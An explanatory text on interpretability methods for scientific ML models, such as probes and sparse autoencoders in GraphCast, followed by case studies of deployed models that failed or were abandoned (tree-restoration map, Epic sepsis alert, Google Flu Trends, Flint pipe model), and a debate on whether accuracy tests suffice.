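A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a known quantity from a network's activity. To look for snow in a river-flow network, a researcher runs the network on many days of weather, records its activity v for each day and finds out how much snow, y, was on the ground. The researcher then chooses the weights w and constant a in

ŷ = w·v + a

so that the estimate ŷ is as close as possible to y, and tests the formula on other years or basins. The network itself does not change, unlike in the inductive bias probe that Vafa and colleagues used on planetary orbits. For a yes-or-no question, the probe converts the same sum into a probability. The formula is simple on purpose. A more powerful probe could calculate the snow itself from traces of temperature and precipitation in the activity, even if the network never did so.

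An LSTM's memory cells are a natural place to look, because they carry numbers from one day to the next. The value m of a cell on day t is

mₜ = fₜ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

where fₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the cell keeps, and iₜgₜ is what the new day adds. A cell could store snow by keeping everything in cold weather and losing some in a thaw. For example, ten snowy days that each add 4 units bring the cell to 40. If f then drops to 0.8, the cell falls to about 20 after three warm days.

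Kratzert and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, the memory cells of their LSTM tracked the amount of snow in a basin, although the training data had no direct information on snow apart from total precipitation. They say this gives at least some confidence that the network learned part of the physical process instead of a spurious correlation.

The finding is encouraging, but snow comes and goes with the seasons, so a cell that only followed the time of year would also match it fairly well. Comparing snowy winters with unusually dry ones would help to distinguish the two. The network may also store the amount of snow without using it. In an invented network, one internal number h₁ equals the snow on the ground, another, h₂, equals the temperature, and

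predicted flow = 3h₂ + 0h₁

A probe recovers the snow perfectly from h₁, but setting h₁ to zero does not change the forecast. This network would predict a spring flood even after a winter without precipitation, as the LSTM for the Ishikari River did.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only quantities that a researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find recurring patterns that nobody specified in advance. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied one to GraphCast. The model represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 numbers at each, and updates these numbers in 16 layers. A single number may respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder is used to find combinations of numbers, called features.

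For the activity v at one mesh point, the autoencoder computes

α = TopK(W_enc(v − b))  and  v̂ = W_dec α + b

The matrix W_enc turns the 512 numbers into scores for 4,096 features. In the version that MacMillan and Ouellette analysed most closely, TopK kept the 32 highest scores and set the rest to zero. The matrix W_dec holds one direction for each feature, b is a constant offset, and v̂ is the reconstructed activity. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the loss

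‖v − v̂‖² + β‖(v − v̂) − ṽ‖²

The first term measures what the reconstruction missed. The second, with β = 1/32, trains "dead" features to produce ṽ, an estimate of the missing part. These features never reach the top 32, so they would otherwise never improve. The loss does not refer to weather or reward features that people can recognise, so researchers have to interpret the features afterwards.

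For example, suppose the activity is (3, 4) and an autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. An autoencoder limited to one feature would use the third. Both descriptions are exact, so which one corresponds to how the network works cannot be determined from the activity alone.

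### What the features in GraphCast match

MacMillan and Ouellette trained their autoencoders on activity from GraphCast's eighth layer as the model made six-hour forecasts from 40 years of ERA5 data. Some features followed the daily cycle, such as one active over especially dry land in the early morning. Others matched the tropical rain belt, rainforests or heating in deserts. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. The researchers suggest that GraphCast inferred this from other data, but note that they showed only a correlation.

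Researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters, which had learned nothing about weather. The autoencoder's features still had daily and seasonal cycles, because the input data have them, and most of its strongest features were active in particular regions of the globe. A daily rhythm or a fixed location is therefore poor evidence that GraphCast learned something. Features from the trained model appeared to match weather patterns much better, though this was a visual comparison.

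To look for cyclones, the researchers fitted a probe to each of the autoencoder's features separately and compared its output with a catalogue of storms. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48. F1 combines the share of flagged points that were in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the probe flagged, and it would be 0.48 if both shares were 48%. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 was in a cyclone, so flagging every point would score 0.0002. The best single number from GraphCast's raw activity scored 0.01. A probe that combined all 512 numbers might do much better, so this shows that the autoencoder made the cyclone signal easier to find, but not that the signal was absent from the raw activity.

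The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. A single raw number scored 0.30, more than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. For blocking, in which a stationary weather system holds up the usual flow, no feature scored above 0.1. Failing to find a feature does not show that GraphCast lacks the information, because the autoencoder may have spread it over many features.

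### Changing a feature and watching the forecast

To find out whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature's strength during a forecast. They multiplied its score αⱼ by 1 + γ, rebuilt the activity and added back the part that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The new activity is therefore

v_new = v + γ αⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's direction. GraphCast then continued from v_new, and the researchers repeated the change at every step of a ten-day forecast.

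They started with Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as it began to strengthen rapidly. The predicted storm became stronger as they raised γ from −0.5 to 0.5. At 0.5 its growth was physically impossible, but at the other settings the storm kept roughly the same path and weakened over land. At intermediate settings, wind and pressure also stayed close to the balance that FourCastNet's forecasts broke in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

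The forecast therefore depends on activity in this direction. It is less clear that the feature contains a full physical description of a cyclone because, as MacMillan and Ouellette note, later layers may have restored the balance after the change.

They also found "grid-locked" features, which follow the structure of GraphCast's mesh and often have no relation to the weather. They called these features spurious but did not determine whether the features harm the forecasts. Gu and Last tested this in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026). They rotated the input weather around the globe and identified six features that stayed at the same mesh points instead of moving with the weather. Setting one of these features to zero increased the 48-hour error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing another feature with similar coverage made almost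 no difference.

An auditor who looked only at features with a recognisable meaning would have missed one that the forecast depends on. However, a feature that is always active at the same points may act as a constant that later layers rely on. Setting it to zero creates activity unlike any in training, which could itself cause errors. Fixing the feature at its usual value would show whether its small variations matter. Many of the other features tied to fixed grid points had smaller effects.

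### Correcting cyclone forecasts from the inside

GraphCast tends to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. Gu and Last tried to correct this in seven storms by changing one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with vorticity (rotation) near the surface. Returning these features to their usual storm-free levels reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Changing three comparison features, which were active about as often worldwide, had a median effect below 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, those features had only about 2% of the activity of the convection group, so changing them there could hardly have had much effect.

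Amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last chose the best strength for each storm after seeing the result. A forecaster would have to choose it in advance. They therefore also chose each storm's setting from the other six storms, and compared the results with an ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error of the other six:

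| Correction | Median error, strength chosen in hindsight (hPa) | Median error, chosen from other storms (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Convection feature | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | – | 2.3 |

Without any correction, the median error was about 6.4 hPa. The convection feature made the error worse in the fairer test. For Typhoon Haishen, it rose from 4.9 to 12.9 hPa. The vorticity feature worked well, but so did the bias correction, which requires no knowledge of GraphCast's internal activity. Changing a feature has the advantage of altering the whole predicted storm, whereas the bias correction changes only the reported pressure.

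Gu and Last measured these errors against ERA5, whose lowest pressures for the seven storms were more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast could therefore match ERA5 closely and still badly underestimate a storm's strength.

### Different autoencoders find different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues examined this problem in GraphCast. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer, changing only the random seed, and compared the learned features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

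In each autoencoder, the researchers picked the feature that best matched the cyclones' positions. Across the autoencoders, this feature's median F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.31, which makes it look like the only cyclone feature, to 0.03, which makes the choice almost arbitrary. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would not know which kind of result they had.

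Liu and colleagues also measured how widely the information was spread. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total match with some property of the storms, then

effective number of features = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The measure is 4 when four features have equal shares and 1 when one feature has the whole share. In the main autoencoder, it was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The individual features differed between autoencoders, but in every autoencoder several features carried information about each property, and fewer carried information about both position and pressure pattern. Claims about this overall arrangement are therefore more reproducible than claims about a particular feature.

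The arrangement also appeared in all 16 layers. From the eighth layer onwards, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, which makes sense because GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Mathai and colleagues, who found that GraphCast features track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist across layers. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) used weather models' own decoders to turn the activity of intermediate layers into weather maps, and saw weather features such as fronts develop gradually.

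Liu and colleagues did not change any features, and they say their results show correspondence but do not show that the model uses the features. They studied one model over two years and did not test how the number of features or the limit of 32 affects the results.

Autoencoders also leave some of a model's activity unexplained. Allowing more active features reduces the unexplained activity but makes each description harder to read. When MacMillan and Ouellette changed a feature, they kept the unexplained activity in place so that the reconstruction error would not disturb the forecast. Any process that depends on that activity therefore stayed hidden. They also examined only the mesh points, although GraphCast passes information through the 327,660 connections between them as well.

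In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) argues that standard autoencoders produce dead or redundant features and combine several physical processes in a single feature. Cheon's alternative gives each feature its own curved response, and 95.2% of its features were active in SONNY, a weather model. This addresses dead features, but an active feature may still lack a clear meaning.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data

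None of the GraphCast experiments by MacMillan and Ouellette, Liu and colleagues, or Gu and Last tested whether the model's internal activity could be used to predict its failures, such as the heat records it missed in 2022. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested the general idea on small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

In one study, researchers trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring the brackets to be properly nested. The string "(())" passes both rules, while "))((" passes only the first. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed from one another in how they classified unfamiliar strings like "))((". This is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification.

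A transformer's attention heads are sets of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. In some networks, a head consistently distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places. Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in ordinary data and used it to predict which networks would follow the rule for nesting brackets on unfamiliar strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with the pattern mostly followed the rule, and the pattern was present in 68% of all networks that did.

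They then tested predictions on networks that they had not used to fit the predictors. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| The bracket-tracking pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, knowing how a network had been trained was more useful than examining its attention, but examining attention was useful in new settings.

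The attention pattern could predict a network's behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues replaced all the attention weights with equal ones. Networks with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with another type followed it more often, so their attention had been suppressing the rule. This contrast appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used ordinary strings for the classification instead, equal weights tended to make networks with either type of head follow the rule less often.

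A second experiment shows more clearly that a pattern inside a model can predict its behaviour without causing it. In 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern predicted which rule a network would use on unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but removing the pattern left the networks' behaviour essentially unchanged.

In the bracket experiment, equalising the attention weights lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Researchers who test an intervention only in ordinary conditions could therefore overlook a part of the network that matters after a distribution shift.

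Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules and had many networks to compare, whereas a forecasting service usually has one large model and no list of the ways it might generalise. A realistic next step would be to repeat the test on weather models whose failures are already known. Sun and colleagues' versions of FourCastNet, trained with and without strong tropical storms, would suit this well because they predicted ordinary weather about equally well. Researchers could examine each version's internal activity in ordinary weather, predict which versions would fail on Category 5 storms, and then test those predictions.

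Such a test would meet the standard set by Lee and colleagues, who require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none of the four families of methods they rate currently meets all three requirements. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible and only possibly falsifiable or predictive, citing a feature linked to a language model's refusals that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text. They also rate attention as failing all three requirements, which seems too strict as a general verdict because attention patterns predicted behaviour in both of Li and colleagues' experiments.

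None of the three GraphCast studies reports that a forecasting service adopted, changed or rejected a model because of its findings. ECMWF put its own AI model into operation in February 2025, ten months before MacMillan and Ouellette's paper. Gu and Last say that researchers need to test more storms, regions, hazards and models before such features can serve as diagnostics in an audit.

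## What has happened when models were used without these checks?

The evidence that faulty models caused harm varies in strength. In some cases, investigators can trace harm to a decision about a model. In others, people found errors in predictions already in use, but nobody measured the damage. The weakest evidence comes from published predictions that could have misled people but have no recorded effect on any decision, such as the much-criticised 2019 global tree-restoration map.

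### A map of where trees could grow

Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019), in *The global tree restoration potential*, tried to map how much tree cover the Earth could support without human activity. They used satellite images to estimate tree cover in 78,774 half-hectare plots, mostly in protected areas, then trained a random forest to predict it from ten measures of climate, soil and terrain. The model predicted that the world's land could support 4.4 billion hectares of tree canopy, compared with 2.8 billion today. Subtracting existing trees, cropland and towns left 0.9 billion hectares. The team calculated that restoring this canopy could store 205 gigatonnes of carbon (GtC) once the trees matured, and in the abstract they called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date".

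The paper reports an R² of 0.86, and 0.71 in five-fold cross-validation. The higher figure appears to describe the fit to the training plots, so 0.71 is the better guide to the model's accuracy, though it may also be too high. The *Supplementary Material for The global tree restoration potential* (2019) mentions no attempt to keep test plots away from training plots, and random folds can make a map seem more accurate than it is. Most plots also had either almost no trees or almost complete cover. A model can score well on such data by distinguishing desert from rainforest, even if it predicts tree cover poorly in the savannas between them.

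The team did look at where the model was uncertain by comparing the maps from the five rounds of cross-validation. The predicted cover varied by less than one percentage point in deserts and dense forests, but by about 15 points where the prediction was near 50%.

### Most of the disputed carbon was in the soil

Three months later, *Science* published several critical comments. Veldman, Aleman and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on “The global tree restoration potential”*, argued that the carbon estimate was about five times too large. Their corrections work out roughly as follows:

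| Correction | Carbon removed (GtC) | Carbon left (GtC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 205 |
| Realistic gains in soil carbon | 98 | 107 |
| No planting in boreal forest, tundra or mountain grassland | 17 | 90 |
| No planting in savanna, other grassland or shrubland | 48 | 42 |

The soil correction makes up 60% of the total reduction and does not involve machine learning. Bastin and colleagues converted tree cover into carbon by multiplying it by the carbon density of a full forest, including its soil. In the tropics this density was 282.5 tonnes per hectare, so they counted a gain of 141 tonnes per hectare on land that went from no trees to half cover. But a humid tropical savanna already has about 174 tonnes per hectare in its soil, and the method counted some of that as a gain from planting trees.

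Comparing the result with earlier estimates would have revealed a possible problem before publication. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the carbon per hectare was double previously published figures, according to *The claim that global tree restoration is our most effective climate change solution* (Lang, 2019), a post on a campaign blog. Bastin and colleagues replied that those figures used a different definition of forest. Their reply has some merit, because they counted hectares of canopy instead of hectares of land. Their 205 GtC comes to 228 tonnes per hectare of canopy, but only about 117 tonnes per hectare when spread over the 1.75 billion hectares of land they thought could become forest. However, the definition of forest does not affect how much carbon is already in savanna soil.

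The correction for cold regions is also separate from the model's accuracy. Dark conifers absorb sunlight that snow would reflect, and at high latitudes this warming can outweigh the benefit of the carbon they store. Bastin and colleagues agreed that this can happen but said calculating it was beyond the scope of their study.

### A forest model without fire

The savanna correction does concern the model. Veldman and colleagues argue that where annual rainfall is between about 500 and 2,500 mm, no statistical model can predict tree cover properly without including fire and, where they survive, large grazing and browsing animals. None of the model's ten inputs measured fire or these animals.

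An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that land with a certain climate and soil has 90% tree cover if it seldom burns and 10% if it burns often. Among the protected plots, 80% seldom burn, but only 40% of the land outside protected areas does:

model's prediction: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

true average outside: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%

The model is right on average for the protected plots, so ordinary cross-validation would show no bias, but the model overestimates tree cover elsewhere by 32 percentage points. A check for unfamiliar climates and soils would not reveal this error either. Bastin and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind and concluded that, on average, only about 8% of the map was extrapolation.

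Two places on the map fit this explanation. Veldman and colleagues say the map assigns 75–100% tree cover to the western Llanos, a huge savanna in Colombia, presumably because the nearby protected areas are in rainforest. It also marks parts of Yellowstone National Park as opportunities for planting trees, although protected areas were supposed to show the natural amount of tree cover. The uncertainty map gave a further clue, because the predictions of the model's five versions differed more for central Africa's wet forests than for those of Asia and South America. The supplement itself suggests that these African ecosystems could exist as either dense forest or open land.

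In 2019, the team could have exposed the problem by reporting the error separately for savannas, comparing the map with natural savannas outside protected areas, or asking savanna ecologists what was missing. REDD-Monitor's *The trouble with trees* (2020) recounts that a 2015 paper had already objected to an earlier restoration atlas because it treated 900 million hectares of ancient grassland and savanna as suitable for trees. Feature attribution would not have helped much, because it only estimates the contributions of inputs the model already has.

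### What the authors conceded

In their reply, as Lang quotes it, Bastin and colleagues maintained that their original estimates were accurate. They said they had shown where trees "can" exist, not where anyone "should" plant them. This distinction is reasonable, and their paper did warn that restoration must not destroy native grasslands. But the paper also described the 0.9 billion hectares as areas that would "naturally support woodlands and forests", which doesn't fit a savanna that could become a forest if people put out its fires.

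They did change the abstract, which now calls tree restoration "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions to date". In May 2020 they published an *Erratum for the Report* (2020) that clarified or corrected three points. Sterman and Kapmeier (2020), in *Can trees solve the climate crisis?*, quote the erratum's statement about the claim that tree restoration is the most effective solution to climate change: "This was incorrect."

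Bastin later led work on a new map that includes fire and wild herbivores. In a preprint, *Potential alternative land covers on Earth* (Bastin, Latte and colleagues, 2024), the model predicts 56% tree cover in the West Sudanian savanna with no fires and 33% with a fire every two years. The published version, *Global alternatives of natural vegetation cover*, estimates that changes in fire and herbivory could alter the vegetation on at least 675 million hectares. Even with fire and herbivores included, the world's potential tree cover is about 5.7 billion hectares, compared with 4.4 billion in the 2019 study. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the increase, but the higher total suggests that leaving out fire mainly puts trees in the wrong places, rather than inflating the global total.

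In *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues (2025) were stricter, counting land as potential forest only if the 2019 map and another global map both indicated dense forest with low uncertainty. This left 2,393 million hectares. Removing places that had burned at least twice in about 20 years took away only another 150 million. Most of the rest was already forest. Excluding that, along with farmland, wetlands and other unsuitable land, left 195 million hectares, which is 71–92% less than earlier global maps had shown.

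Veldman is a co-author of this study, so it isn't an independent assessment of the dispute. Its total is also small partly because it deliberately defines forest narrowly, as having at least 60% tree cover. Still, the team used the 2019 map as an input, so they thought it was informative where its uncertainty was low. Showing people only those parts of the map would have avoided much of the trouble, and the original supplement included the uncertainty estimates needed to do this.

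### What people did with the map

Fesenmyer and colleagues write that the map launched the Trillion Trees movement. Sterman and Kapmeier say that the paper and its press coverage led to plans to plant a trillion trees. Anyone can still view the map as a layer in the online tool Earth Map. The map clearly influenced public debate, but this is not evidence that anyone planted trees in a particular savanna because of it.

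The map is not to blame for all the problems with forest restoration in Africa. Under the AFR100 initiative, African countries have pledged to restore 133.6 million hectares. The Gambian newspaper The Point reports a study by Kate Parr and colleagues, who found that 70.1 million of those hectares, just over half, are not naturally forest. In 18 countries, the pledge exceeds the country's total forest area. Nicola Stevens, a co-author, says in the University of Liverpool's *‘Misguided’ reforestation programmes could threaten vast areas of tropical grasslands* (2024) that the rush to plant trees is bringing money to poorly assessed projects.

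The 2019 map can't have started AFR100, because Bastin and colleagues' paper already lists it among existing initiatives. REDD-Monitor traces the initiative's target areas to older maps, such as the World Resources Institute's restoration atlas. Pledges also don't show that trees were planted. Showing that the 2019 map caused harm would require finding a project that used it to choose a site, then measuring what happened to the grassland, its water and its carbon.

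The map may also have done harm by distracting people from cutting emissions. Sterman and Kapmeier used a climate simulation to test planting on 900 million hectares from 2020. In the simulation, the trees removed 348 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, less than half of the original headline's 205 GtC (about 752 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide), and lowered the temperature by about 0.1 °C. This makes the headline look badly misleading. The simulation doesn't show that any government cut emissions more slowly because of the map, and Bastin and colleagues said there was no trade-off between planting trees and cutting emissions.

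### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Medicine offers better evidence because hospitals record what happens to each patient. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 when the model was tested on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

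With a warning threshold that Epic had recommended, the model would have flagged 18% of stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. In round numbers,

stays with sepsis: 2,552, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709

stays flagged: about 6,900, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis

Doctors would therefore have had about seven false alarms for every correct one, and no warning for two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

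Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined and when it was judged to have begun. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model again at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which resembles leakage. A score that rises after a doctor has acted isn't useful as an early warning.

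This case belongs in the middle category because a widely used model made wrong predictions, but no one has counted the patients harmed. The model may not have made care worse overall. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune it before using it. In a randomised trial in an American emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings. Even a mediocre model can help if it prompts staff to look at the right patients. An accuracy score alone doesn't measure that benefit, so the whole warning system has to be tested in a trial.

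A hospital could have caught the fault before using the model in care. It could have run the model on its own records without showing clinicians the predictions, discarded every prediction made after treatment began and compared the rest with its patients' outcomes. This test didn't require understanding the model's internal workings. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Training on local data addresses differences between hospitals, but each hospital still has to test the retrained model on predictions made early enough to affect treatment.

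### A flu forecast that lost to old data

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, because the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out a week or two late. Its developers screened 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because they are popular in winter for other reasons.

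Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the start of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised it. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the revised service overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. They suggest that Google's changes to its search engine contributed, for instance by recommending further searches to people who had looked up their symptoms. The same amount of flu would then produce more searches, which is concept shift.

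This is another case of wrong predictions in use without proof of harm, since the CDC kept collecting its own figures and doctors did not depend on Google's. In the most informative check, which also took the least work, Lazer and colleagues forecast flu from the CDC's figures of a few weeks earlier. Their average error was about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the CDC's figures with Google's estimates reduced the error further, so the searches contained useful information that Google's model was using badly. Google could have run this comparison every week, because new CDC figures kept arriving. It stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

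### The cost of ignoring a good model

Refusing to use a model can also do harm. After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, the city had to replace the pipes that connected homes to the water mains, but its records of which pipes were lead were incomplete and often wrong. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that estimated the chance of a hazardous pipe at each home from property data, the old records and the results of earlier excavations. Each new excavation added a verified result to the model's training data.

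Madrigal (2019) reported the results in *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, an article in *The Atlantic*. By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a hit rate of about 70%. In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, took over and stopped using the model. Crews then checked 10,531 homes and found pipes to replace at only 1,567, or 15%. To find 1,000 hazardous pipes,

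at a hit rate of 70%: 1,000 / 0.70 ≈ 1,430 excavations

at a hit rate of 15%: 1,000 / 0.15 ≈ 6,670 excavations

This is the only one of these cases in which a decision about a model led to a measurable cost. The difference between the two rates overstates the effect, because crews had already dealt with many of the homes most likely to have lead pipes, and the hit rate would have fallen anyway. But many homes with a high predicted risk were still waiting while crews dug elsewhere, so the falling supply of lead pipes is unlikely to explain most of the drop. A fair comparison would set the model's predictions for the homes where crews dug in 2018 against its predictions for the homes they left alone.

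The reported reasons for dropping the model were political. Residents wanted to know why a crew had dug up a neighbour's yard and not theirs, and city leaders could avoid that question by having crews work through whole streets. Some residents also had good reason to distrust official assurances that their pipes were safe, and more evidence of the model's accuracy might not have satisfied them. A plain explanation for each address, such as the age of the house and what crews had found next door, might have helped, although nobody tested this. The city agreed in a 2019 legal settlement to return to the model.

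Crews recorded what they found at every home, so by early 2018 the city could already have compared hit rates at high-risk and low-risk addresses each month. This simple check would have exposed the mistake by showing that the model still worked. The city could also have kept checking a random sample of low-risk homes, which would have both reassured residents and tested the model.

### Why environmental harm is hard to find

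Few studies have documented harm from machine-learning models in environmental management, but this is weak evidence that the models are safe. Studies of models for wildfire detection, flood warning, water quality, fisheries and conservation planning mostly compare predictions with past observations. Few examine what people decided based on the predictions and what happened as a result.

Some of the scarcity may be real. Makhlouf, Leiker and colleagues, a group of environmental professionals, say in *Situating AI in Environmental Science* that government agencies and non-profit organisations tend to adopt AI cautiously because they worry about risk and public accountability. Models have fewer chances to do harm if people rarely act on them without checking them. But the claim about caution is the group's impression, and they don't report how many agencies use such models or what happened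 when they did.

Each forest carbon credit depends on a prediction that researchers can check later. Developers of a conservation project predict how much forest would disappear without it, then sell credits for the forest they expect to save. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 projects with similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and only about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions. The predictions were usually simple projections of past trends, not machine learning, and supporters of the projects dispute the choice of comparison areas. If the result is roughly right, companies used some credits to justify emissions that had not been offset. Part of the error may come from incentives, because developers earn more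 when they predict more deforestation. Comparing the predictions with deforestation in similar unprotected areas every year would have exposed the error, whatever its cause.

In many other uses, acting on the model's predictions hides its errors. Suppose a model flags 100 of a county's 1,000 wells as likely to be contaminated, and the county tests only those. It finds contamination in 60 and concludes that the model works well. If it also tested a random 90 of the other 900 wells and found contamination in nine, it would estimate that about 90 of the 900 were contaminated. The model would have found only 60 of about 150 contaminated wells, or 40%. Without the random tests, families could keep drinking from the other 90 wells, and no one would connect their illnesses with the model.

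## Is mechanistic understanding needed if a model passes its tests?

Hospitals could have found the fault in the sepsis alarm, and Google the fault in its flu estimates, by comparing the relevant predictions and outcomes, without knowing how either model worked. These cases support the view that good tests are enough, but in both the outcomes were available. The dispute is mostly about models that will be used in conditions nobody has recorded yet.

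### Judging models by accuracy

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that most statisticians assume an equation for how nature produced the data, fit it and draw conclusions from its coefficients. A small minority, including Breiman, treat nature's process as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on test data. He distrusted the assumed equations because many of them fit almost equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a regression. Many of these regressions typically come within 1% of the best fit, and each gives a different account of which inputs matter.

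Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to find out why the model works. His example was a set of records from 155 hepatitis patients, each with 19 measurements. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% and a random forest for 12.3%. The forest relied mainly on two closely correlated measurements that the regression had not ranked among its most important. When Breiman gave the regression only one of them, its error fell to 15.7%, so he had used the opaque model to find a better simple one. But that improvement amounts to fewer than three patients, and he seems to have picked the measurement using all the patients, which is a form of leakage.

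The statistician D. R. Cox disagreed with Breiman in a comment printed with the article. Cox accepted, somewhat against his instincts, that an opaque model may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts and real-time flood forecasts. But he said people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, or the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

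Breiman quoted this passage and replied, "I agree." When data are too scarce for prediction but a decision is needed, he thought it reasonable to combine them with scientific common sense and subject knowledge. He also agreed with another commentator, Bruce Hoadley, that accuracy on a test sample does not guarantee accuracy later. He proposed gathering data in the new context and using them to rebuild the model. This works for next year's floods but not for the climate of 2070, because data from that climate do not exist yet.

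### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a broader kind of reliability. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. By this definition, most scientific computing, including simulations built on known physics, is opaque to everyone. Meteorologists know the equations in a weather model, but none could check every calculation behind tomorrow's forecast.

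Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the model or its assumptions;
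- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- expert knowledge of the subject.

Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general. It requires much more than a good test score, and expert knowledge can include knowledge of mechanisms. However, a model's past successes occurred under particular conditions. A flood model may be reliable while a river stays within its banks and unreliable once it overflows. Someone has to judge whether the earlier successes are evidence about the next flood, and counting them is not enough to decide this.

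Another difficulty, according to Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, is that some philosophers have dealt with the opacity of AI and others with agency when people depend on machines for knowledge, but none have dealt with both at once. For a land manager, this means in practice that somebody should be able to answer for a wrong prediction.

### Readable models and right reasons

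In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or rainfall, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

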